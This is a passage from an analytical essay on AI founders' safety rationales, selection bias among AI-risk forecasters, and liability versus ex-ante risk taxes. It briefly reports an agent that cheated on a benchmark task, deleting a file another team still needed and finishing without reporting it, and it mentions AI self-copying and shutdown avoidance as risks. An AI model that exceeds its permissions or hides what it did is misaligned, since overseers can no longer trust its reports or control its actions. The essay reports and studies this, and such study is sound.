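In the same email, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The staff would get startup-like pay, but the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, according to the version in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Google already owned DeepMind, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes Musk's alarm at DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two of his co-founders recalled his concern that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". So the founders were worried about what a rival would do with an AI that worked, as well as what a badly made one might do by itself. That November, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman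 told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that could endanger humanity.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei writes that he had wondered whether to work in the field at all. He concluded that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. This is the clearest statement of the argument by any founder. But he published it in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it is weaker evidence of his beliefs in 2021 than a private email from that time would be.

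In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they promised a single product, a safe superintelligence. They planned to advance its capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead, and expected that having no other products would shield them from short-term commercial pressure. They relied on their confidence that they could build the technology safely, and didn't argue, as Altman had in his email, that someone worse would build it otherwise.

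People who had helped build OpenAI have started at least three new companies, including xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. None of these companies has driven out the developer its founders worried about. Google and OpenAI are both still at the frontier.

### The argument premise by premise

The case for entering has four premises:

1. Somebody will build the AI anyway.
2. The founder's version would be safer.
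3. The founder's entry won't speed up development enough to cancel the benefit.
4. The company will stay safer under competitive pressure.

Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the founder stays out. A founder who enters has a chance *q* of building the system that matters before a rival does. The founder's system would reduce the risk by *d* compared with the rival's, but the extra competition adds *a* to the risk whoever wins. The total risk with entry is *r* − *qd* + *a*, so entry lowers the risk only if *qd* is greater than *a*.

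This explains how the founder and the critic in the previous section could both start from a 20% risk and still disagree about the company. If the founder thinks *q* is 30%, *d* is 10 points and *a* is 1 point, the founder will estimate that the company lowers the risk to 18%. If the critic thinks the company would be no safer than its rivals and would add 2 points by speeding up the race, the critic will estimate that it raises the risk to 22%.

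Karpf rejects the premise that somebody will build the AI anyway. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find worth building. Even if somebody else would build it, they might do so ten years later, and those ten years count as part of *a* if safety researchers would have used them well. Each founder who acts on the premise also makes it more plausible to the next one.

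Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you could build it more safely than your competitors. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

The safety difference, *d*, depends on which rival the founder displaces. Altman had Google in mind. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. But the rival a company displaces may not be the one it fears. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game. To the extent that Anthropic displaces OpenAI, the relevant *d* is the difference between those two companies, which is probably much smaller than the difference between Anthropic and a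 careless dictatorship.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". For example, Google hurried out its own chatbot after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces that the center has signed a statement making the same complaint about Anthropic, which warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first".

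### Three founders who each think they are the safest

Suppose one company is building a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three founders consider competing with it, one after another. Each founder thinks their own system would carry a 10% risk and everyone else's would carry 20%. Every company in the race is equally likely to finish first, and each new entrant speeds up the race, which adds 2 percentage points of risk.

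The first founder would have a one in two chance of winning, so entering seems to remove 5 points of risk and add 2. The second would have a one in three chance, so entering seems to remove 3.3 points. The third would have a one in four chance, so entering seems to remove 2.5 points. All three do the arithmetic correctly and enter.

But at most one of them can be the only safe developer. The table shows the total risk in several cases, assuming that a founder who is wrong builds a system as dangerous as the first company's.

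| Who enters | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| Only a founder who is right | 17% |
| All three, and one is right | 23.5% |
| All three, and none is right | 26% |
| All three, and every one of their systems carries a 10% risk | 18.5% |

The founders would all agree on the 23.5% figure, because each believes that exactly one of the four systems is of the safer kind. They disagree only about which one. Each also believes that quitting would raise the total risk to 24%, because it would leave three dangerous systems. In reality, the risk would fall to 20.7% if one of the mistaken founders quit, and to 17% if both did.

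These numbers are invented, and different ones would favor the founders. If each entrant added less than about 0.8 points of risk, the total would fall even if only one founder were right. A founder also needs to be only sufficiently safer than the developer they displace, not the safest of all, as the last row of the table shows.

Still, people are bad at ranking themselves. Most of the business owners in the American survey rated themselves above their peers, a common tendency called the better-than-average effect. If three founders are each 70% sure of being the safest, their probabilities add up to 210%, even though only one of them can be the safest.

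The founders could correct for this with Smith and Winkler's method, which moves each estimate toward what one would have expected before making it. If founders are typically no safer than the existing company, and their errors vary as much as the real differences do, each should halve the claimed advantage from 10 points to 5. The first founder would still enter, expecting to remove 2.5 points and add 2. The second and third would stay out because they would expect to remove only 1.7 and 1.25 points.

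All three founders in the example are pessimistic about AI, which is part of the reason they enter. They are selected for optimism about themselves. Suppose a founder believes they can halve whatever risk a rival would run. If the rival's risk is 4%, entering first removes 1 percentage point of risk but adds 2 through acceleration, so the founder stays out. If the rival's risk is 20%, entering first removes 5 points and still adds 2, so the founder goes ahead. If the harm from acceleration instead grows in proportion to the danger, greater pessimism no longer makes founders more likely to enter, but it doesn't keep them out either.

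### What outsiders find when they compare developers

Developers differ in safety, and outsiders can measure some of the differences. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three companies, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives xAI's score.

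The security company Gray Swan tests the models themselves. In December it launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The cheating rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

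| Developer | Safety index score, out of 4 | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Replacing xAI with either of the top two companies would probably make a real difference, which supports the premise that some developers are safer than others. But a founder's fear of AI evidently doesn't guarantee a careful company. xAI's founder helped start OpenAI because he feared what Google would do with AI, yet Google now scores about three times as high as xAI on the index, whose reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

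A different company also comes first on each measure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and now run the company with the highest index score, but OpenAI's best model cheats about a fifth as often as Anthropic's. Because safety can be measured in many ways, several companies can honestly believe they are the safest, each emphasizing what it does well. The gap between two of Google's models is also larger than the gap between most companies, so treating safety as a fixed trait of a developer can be misleading.

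Neither measure estimates the chance of a catastrophe. Companies earn credit on the index for publishing policies and answering questions, which they could do well while building something dangerous. Cheating on everyday tasks is closer to the danger that worries founders, but a model that rarely cheats on them might still be unsafe when it is far more capable. No company got more than a C− on the index's measure of existential safety, the one closest to catastrophic risk, so a founder could be right that their company is the safest of the group even if it is not safe enough.

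METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

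That is reassuring about the models of summer 2026, but it barely supports the argument that Anthropic should build them because it is safer. If limited capability keeps the risk low, a rival's equally limited model would be about as safe. The safeguards and training that are supposed to set Anthropic apart matter only when models can do serious damage, and METR had less confidence in those measures.

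The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their text, though it made no redactions. METR got much better access for a second study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

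METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying the information could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution for a company worried about acceleration, but it means outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the evidence.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing its own failures, since a company that hid them would look safer to outsiders than one that published them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

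### Influence on rivals, laws and research

A company could reduce risk without displacing a rival if its example or research made other developers safer. If this reduction is *s*, entry helps when *qd* + *s* is greater than *a*, so even a company no safer than its rivals could help by entering.

Amodei relies heavily on this kind of influence, which he calls a "race to the top". Competitors can copy the practices that attract recruits, and they can adopt any safety research Anthropic publishes. In a reply to the activist Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says Anthropic played a key role in passing California's frontier AI law and argued for a stronger version. He also says the company's strict safeguards against biological misuse are commercially costly. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees that its choices of this kind came at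 substantial cost.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Influence doesn't always make the rules stricter, however. One of Calvin's complaints is about a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

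It is also unclear how close to the frontier a company has to be. Calvin quotes Anthropic as commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, though much better for one that is. If so, a company could stay a little behind, keep part of *s* and add less to *a*. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly influence fades with distance from the frontier, which nobody seems to have measured.

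Similarly, a researcher who joins the new company might otherwise have done the same safety research at a university, or made an existing developer safer, so only the additional research counts toward *s*.

### Whether the safer company stays safer

Developers have published what they would do if their models became too dangerous, so outsiders can check whether they keep those promises under competition. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their own danger limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. The institute asks Anthropic to restore the pause commitments it abandoned in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

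A company can weaken a promise without doing the dangerous thing itself, and a well-meaning one might decide, as Gan's model suggests, that slowing down alone would achieve too little. The weakened promise is therefore poor evidence that the founders were insincere or have stopped worrying.

Anthropic's change to its pledges is better evidence against the premise that a safer company stays safer under pressure. If a company will pause only when its rivals do, then in an emergency its decision to continue depends on the least careful of them. Its safeguards might still be better than theirs, but part of its safety advantage, *d*, disappears when it would matter most. Meta, which didn't enter the field to be safer than its rivals, changed its pledges in the same direction. That is what we would expect if competition influences these decisions more than the founders' original motives do.

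A company might also try to build a lead over its rivals and then use that time for safety work. According to CA23, this is Anthropic's real plan, but its lead will probably be less than a month.

A company that believes it is safer than its rivals can become less cautious as a result. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it license to aggressively favor its business. A founder who is sure that every rival is worse can justify almost anything that keeps the company ahead, including removing a safeguard that slows it down. Good intentions don't prevent this motivated reasoning and may make it harder to notice.

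Founders can account for these pressures before they start by estimating how much safer than their rivals they will be after years of competition, instead of on the first day. If competition would shrink the first founder's advantage from 10 points to 3, entering would remove 1.5 points of risk and add 2, so the founder should stay out.

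## Whether pessimists select into AI safety work

Neither the people who build AI nor the people who warn about it are a random sample. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone probably won't spend a career trying to prevent it. AI safety researchers may therefore be too pessimistic because optimists never joined the field, just as a developer's staff may be too optimistic because pessimists never applied.

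### How a field fills with worried people

The sorting continues after people choose a career. Funders pay for work on problems they already consider serious, and employers prefer recruits who share their concern. Newcomers who find the arguments weak usually leave the field, and rarely spend years writing a rebuttal. For those who stay, salaries, friendships and reputations come to depend on the danger being real, which gives them an incentive to believe in it too.

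The arguments themselves can become lopsided. If hundreds of people look full-time for reasons to worry about AI and hardly anyone looks full-time for reasons to relax, reasons to worry will accumulate faster even if both kinds are equally common.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction. AI developers can pay much more than nonprofits for similar skills, so some worried researchers go to work for them. The pay gap also makes money a poor explanation for pessimism, since a safety researcher who wanted to get rich could build AI instead. Some of the most pessimistic people decide the problem is hopeless and leave the field. Others stay but give lower risk estimates in public to avoid sounding like cranks.

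Selection also affects the professional forecasters used as a neutral comparison group. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is likely to kill everyone may switch to safety work, which lowers the average concern among those who remain.

### What safety researchers believe

Field's survey showed that safety researchers are much more worried than other AI researchers. In 2021, 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk answered a two-question survey. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The answers included 2% and 96%, so some people with low estimates did work in the field.

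In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the two surveys worded the question differently. Selection could produce a gap this large without anyone changing their mind, because nearly half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 10% or more.

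A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* said that citing surveys of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind is like citing specialists in the philosophy of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God. The comparison is a fair warning about headline numbers, but it doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since people may also enter a field because they noticed something important before others did.

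On average, the summit attendees leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, their main worry, and more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. This is weak evidence against the idea that safety leaders exaggerate whatever danger they are paid to work on, though many of them could work on either problem.

### Experts against superforecasters

To get better estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that brought experts together with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. The 169 participants made forecasts, worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

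| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their professions. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts willing to spend months debating existential risks were unusually open to strange ideas.

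Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting each other's answers, which is easier in a small group that talks a lot.

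Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the facts. That may be true, but a person could also expect an uneventful 2024 and a dangerous 2050 without contradiction.

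The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of this progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

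The worried experts may not have understood AI better than superforecasters, because experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were worse. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The scores are therefore a reason to distrust superforecasters who expect slow AI progress, but they don't show who is right about extinction.

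Superforecasters and experts disagree less about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which used a different panel, superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and experts gave 62%.

### Why discussion didn't close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute used an eight-week debate between worried participants and skeptics to test several explanations for their disagreement. Lack of effort was a poor explanation, since the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups also largely agreed about whether very capable AI was coming. The institute reports that the skeptics gave a 90% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

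The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterward. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried participants giving a 40% chance and the skeptics a 30% chance of AI causing extinction or some other severe harm to humanity. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

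The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to reduce the 22.7-point gap between them by only about 1.2 points.

The institute deliberately chose participants who disagreed, so the number on each side doesn't show how common either view is. The worried participants came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the study. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters.

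Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. This is sensible if the peers reached their views independently, but if people became peers because they already agreed, each person is partly counting their own opinion twice.

### Does ranking threats exaggerate the top one?

The optimizer's curse is another reason that estimates of AI risk from people in the field may be too high, even if none of them are biased. People who want to prevent human extinction compare many possible threats and work on the one that looks worst, which is likely to be one they have overestimated.

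The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulates this with 100 threats. Most are very unlikely to cause extinction, and threats ten times as likely to do so are about ten times rarer. A researcher estimates each threat's probability with an error that is typically a factor of 100 in either direction, then picks the highest estimate. In one run, the researcher put the top threat's chance of ending humanity at 6.64%, when it was really 0.00002%. The median overestimate across all runs was a factor of about 60,000.

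Raising or lowering the typical error by a factor of ten changes the overestimate by a factor of about 100. Comparing only ten threats reduces the overestimate to about 1,000. Speculative threats also tend to rank above well-understood ones because their larger errors produce more extreme estimates.

Critics in the comments argued that the model's assumptions produce its result. One said that the true risks in the model varied too little and the errors too much. When titotal changed both, the estimate for the top threat was still more than 100 times too high. Another critic objected that the model practically excludes serious threats from the start. Its formula gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1%. This critic also said that several people had identified the danger from AI independently, often before anyone ranked it against other threats,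 and that the model has no way for evidence to correct an estimate.

The critics are right that nobody should divide an estimate of AI risk by 60,000. titotal calls the power-law assumption "a little dodgy" and says the true factor could be much higher or lower. But a smaller version of the problem probably affects people who chose AI from a list of possible catastrophes. It applies less to someone who became worried by working on AI rather than by comparing catastrophes.

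### When worried staff leave

Suppose a developer has 100 employees. Eighty put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 20 put it at 20%, so the average is 5.6%. If the 20 worried employees quit, the average falls to 2%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

If the 20 leavers join a safety organization whose 20 staff all say 40%, its average falls too, from 40% to 30%. Both averages fall because the leavers were more worried than their old colleagues but less worried than their new ones. Surveys before and after the move would show lower average estimates at both organizations, even though the only change was that 20 people switched jobs.

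If the 20 go to a rival developer that started with the same mix of staff, the first developer's average is 2% and the rival's is 8%. Suppose each developer would build a risky model only if its average estimate were below 4%. Neither would build it before the move, but the first would afterward. The move makes the most optimistic developer more optimistic without changing the average across the industry.

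Some departures fit parts of this pattern. Amodei's group left OpenAI to found a competitor. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic.

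These cases can't show how much average beliefs changed, because that depends on who stayed and who replaced the people who left. People also quit over pay, personal feuds and the chance to run their own company. But a worried employee who leaves gives up a say in later internal arguments, and that loss has to be weighed against whatever they achieve outside.

### Why the two selections don't cancel in action

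In public debate, optimistic developers and pessimistic safety researchers may partly correct each other. But the truth may not lie halfway between them, and "halfway" may not even have a clear meaning. For estimates of 2% and 25%, the ordinary average is 13.5%, while the geometric average, which assumes both are off by the same factor, is about 7%.

Even a perfect balance of opinion wouldn't produce balanced decisions. In the earlier example of a project worth −1, if five developers overestimated its value by 0.5 on average and five safety researchers underestimated it by the same amount, their biases would cancel exactly. If all ten voted and the project needed six votes, it would go ahead only about 0.2% of the time. But if any developer could build it and the researchers could only object, it would still have an 84% chance of going ahead. Adding 500 more pessimists would make no difference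 unless a developer or a government listened to them.

The logic of the unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues describe it, also applies to warnings. The more people who can raise an alarm, the more likely someone is to raise a false one, and the most frightening estimate may get the most attention. But listeners can ignore a false alarm or ask for evidence, while they can't opt out of a catastrophe. Warnings can still do harm. They can cause pointless restrictions, and they can also spur development, as when fear of what Google might build helped persuade Altman and Musk to found OpenAI.

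The situation reverses if pessimists hold a veto. Suppose a new model needs approval from all five safety experts on a panel, who each underestimate its value by 0.5 on average. They would block a model worth +1 about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for unbiased experts, and would almost never approve one worth −1. A regulator that recruits only from the safety field could therefore deprive people of a lot of useful technology while believing it was being careful. The developer can usually apply again with better evidence, but the delay may be too long for patients who need a cure.

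### How to weigh each group's opinion

The number of people in a group who share a view matters less as evidence than what they know and how they came to hold it. Fifty safety researchers who entered the field through the same few arguments don't provide fifty independent estimates.

Developers' staff are the best source on how their current models work, and safety researchers are often the best source on how models could fail. Neither kind of knowledge directly gives a probability of extinction. Superforecasters are useful for checking whether a chain of arguments has led to an overconfident conclusion, but they have predicted AI progress poorly, and nobody has tested them on events a lifetime away.

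Statements that go against a group's usual leaning deserve extra attention because the people who make them can have something to lose. An engineer may give up valuable shares to warn about a model, and a safety researcher may annoy colleagues and funders by saying that a feared danger turned out to be small.

For some decisions, whether one relies on superforecasters or experts may matter less than the gap between their risk estimates suggests. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between ways of reducing existential risk, both groups in the tournament gave the largest share to AI. One skeptic in the later debate said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A person can reject the safety field's highest estimates and still think developers should take far more care.

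## Why liability and risk taxes work poorly on optimists

The standard economic remedy for a company that takes too little care is to charge it for the harm it causes. Under ex-post liability, the developer pays after the harm happens, usually because the victims sue. Under an ex-ante risk tax, it pays beforehand, in an amount based on the regulator's estimate of the expected harm.

If a developer has to pay for all the harm it causes others, its own interests should lead it to make the choices society would make, without an official telling it which precautions to take. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) recommends liability for this reason, arguing that the core problem is that developers don't bear the risks they create. Liability is a good way to correct that gap between a developer's interests and society's. But it influences decisions only through what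 the developer expects to pay, so it does little to restrain a developer that doesn't expect to cause harm.

### One project under liability and under a tax

The earlier project gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails. Society puts the risk of failure at 15%, so it expects to lose 65. Suppose the developer receives the whole gain and bears none of the loss unless the law makes it pay. The table shows what developers with different risk estimates expect from building.

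| Developer's estimate of the risk | No charge | Full liability | Triple damages | Tax of 150 in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +85 | −65 | −365 | −65 |
| 5% | +95 | +45 | −55 | −55 |
| 1% | +99 | +89 | +69 | −51 |

Full liability stops only the developer that already agrees with society. The 5% developer expects to pay 50 in damages, a third of the harm society expects, so it still builds. Damages would have to be multiplied by more than 1.9 to stop it, and by more than 9.9 to stop the 1% developer. No multiple would stop a developer that was certain nothing could go wrong.

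A very large multiple can deter worthwhile projects whose developers are right that the risk is low. Suppose another project has the same stakes, but everyone agrees that its risk is 1%. Its expected benefit to society is 89. Under tenfold damages, its developer would expect 99 − 100 = −1 and abandon it. The right multiple depends on how far each developer underestimates the risk, which a court has no good way to find out.

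The tax of 150 equals society's expected harm, which is 15% of 1,000. It stops all three developers because the amount doesn't depend on what they believe. Even a developer that thought the project perfectly safe would pay 150 to gain 100.

Liability can also strengthen the selection of optimists. The average estimate among the three developers is 7%. Full liability drives out the one at 15%, which leaves an average of 3%, and the project still goes ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned about this winner's-curse dynamic. They conclude that regulators should require important precautions of every company developing sufficiently powerful models, whatever the company thinks of the risk.

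### The general result

Guerreiro and colleagues prove a more general version of this. In their model, one developer can sell an AI product to *N* identical households over two periods. Each additional user slightly increases a harm that every household suffers, including those that don't use the product. The developer can release the product to everyone at once, or first try it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it.

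They start with an ex-post tax equal to the harm that households actually suffer. If the developer and society have the same beliefs, this tax works perfectly, and the developer tests, releases and withdraws the product exactly as society would want. If their beliefs differ, the developer values each sale more highly than society does, by

(*N* + *χ*) × (*h*ₛ − *h*_d).

Here *h*ₛ is the harm that society expects one more user to do to one household, and *h*_d is the harm that the developer expects. The developer's own exposure, *χ*, is 1 if the developer suffers as a household does and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. The gap is therefore the total exposure multiplied by the difference in expected harm.

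For example, suppose there are 1,000 households, the harm doesn't affect the developer, and each user gains 5 from the product. Society expects each additional user to do 0.006 of harm to each household, or 6 in total, so every sale loses society 1. The developer expects only 0.002 per household, so it expects to pay 2 in tax and keep 3. The gap between −1 and +3 is 4, which is the disagreement of 0.004 per household multiplied by 1,000 households. Since the gap grows with the number of people exposed, even a small disagreement matters a lot for a product that could harm everyone.

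An ex-ante tax works better because it uses society's estimate of the harm. If the developer isn't exposed to the harm, charging *N* × *h*ₛ for each user produces the right decision about the final release. An exposed developer also underestimates the danger to itself, so the tax must be slightly higher, by at most a millionth if there are a million households.

Getting developers to test the right amount is harder. An optimistic developer expects the test to show that the product is safe, so it overvalues the information and tests on too many people. Guerreiro and colleagues derive a tax that corrects for this too, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. More optimistic developers would also owe more, so every developer would have a reason to exaggerate its worries. The public risk estimates of AI leaders, already hard to interpret, would become almost useless.

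If the regulator can't observe beliefs, the best flat tax per user is zero for products that should be released widely and the product's entire price for those that shouldn't. These rates lead to the right final release decision, but a tax that takes all the revenue is effectively a ban. For tests, a single rate has to suit the average developer, so it is wrong for most developers. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that required testing followed by an approval decision works better than any such tax.

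*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024, not the Gan of the racing model) is much more favorable to liability. Gans studies two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful, and finds that ex-post liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, an unrestricted ex-ante tax also achieves the best outcome in Gans's model.

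The two results are compatible, because everyone in Gans's model starts with the same probability of harm. Gans also assumes that people learn about harm by using a technology, so a technology in full use for a period without visible harm must be harmless. That may be reasonable for pollution, but a few safe releases provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Gans's case for liability is strong if developers and regulators mostly agree about AI risk, but the result of Guerreiro and colleagues is more relevant if they disagree as much as the surveys suggest people do.

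### Where a tax paid in advance still fails

In the example, the tax allows far fewer harmful projects than liability does. If the risk and the possible loss stay the same but the gain from success varies, society would want the project only if the gain were above 176. The developer who estimates the risk at 5% builds when the gain is above 53 under full liability, and when it is above 158 under the tax. Liability therefore allows harmful projects with gains between 53 and 176, while the tax allows only those between 158 and 176. The tax still allows these because the developer also overestimates its chance of collecting the gain.

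But the tax doesn't correct optimism about profits. If the 5% developer wrongly expects success to earn it 200 instead of 100, it expects to earn 190 − 150 = 40 after tax, so it builds.

A tax also depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk. If officials put the risk at 5%, the tax is only 50 and the 5% developer goes ahead. If their estimate is too high, the tax blocks worthwhile projects. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier warnings that corrective taxes are ineffective when the social cost is hard to estimate, or when the state can't account for everything that affects the expected harm.

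Weil, who used to advocate carbon taxes, thinks this rules out a tax on AI risk. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and officials can count tons, but two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks. Weil added in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, that a regulator able to judge each model's risk accurately could just decide whether to allow the model. Similarly, the best tax Guerreiro and colleagues found for a harmful product amounts to a ban.

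The design of the tax matters a lot for precautions. Suppose success is worth 300, so that society wants the project, and a safety measure costing 20 would cut the risk by a fifth. By society's estimate, the risk falls from 15% to 12%, which is worth 3% of 1,300, or 39. The 5% developer thinks the risk falls from 5% to 4%. The table shows what the measure is worth to this developer under each kind of charge.

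| Charge | Value of the measure to the 5% developer |
|---|---|
| Full liability | 13 |
| A tax that falls from 150 to 120 if it takes the measure | 33 |
| A tax of 150 either way | 3 |

The developer spends the 20 only under the adjustable tax. A flat tax does even worse than liability because the developer gets no discount for being careful. Ex-ante taxes are therefore better at stopping a project that an optimist shouldn't build, but liability can be better at encouraging precautions that officials don't know about or can't observe.

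*In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, a law review article, is more favorable to charging for harm before it happens. It argues that the timing of a charge wouldn't matter if everyone were fully rational, well informed, and always able to borrow or insure. Lawyers have mostly preferred to charge afterward because the government knows more by then. But in the article's simulations, even modest advance information sharply reduces the cost of treating different companies alike. A tax with a few broad risk classes might therefore capture much of the benefit. However, the article's examples include obesity and banking, where officials have far more data than they have on AI catastrophes.

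### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. This problem exists even when nobody is optimistic. Suppose a developer agrees that the original project has a 15% risk but owns only 40. It expects to gain 85 and pay 15% of 40, which is 6, so its expected net gain is 79 and it builds. Tripling the damages would not change this, because it would still pay only 40.

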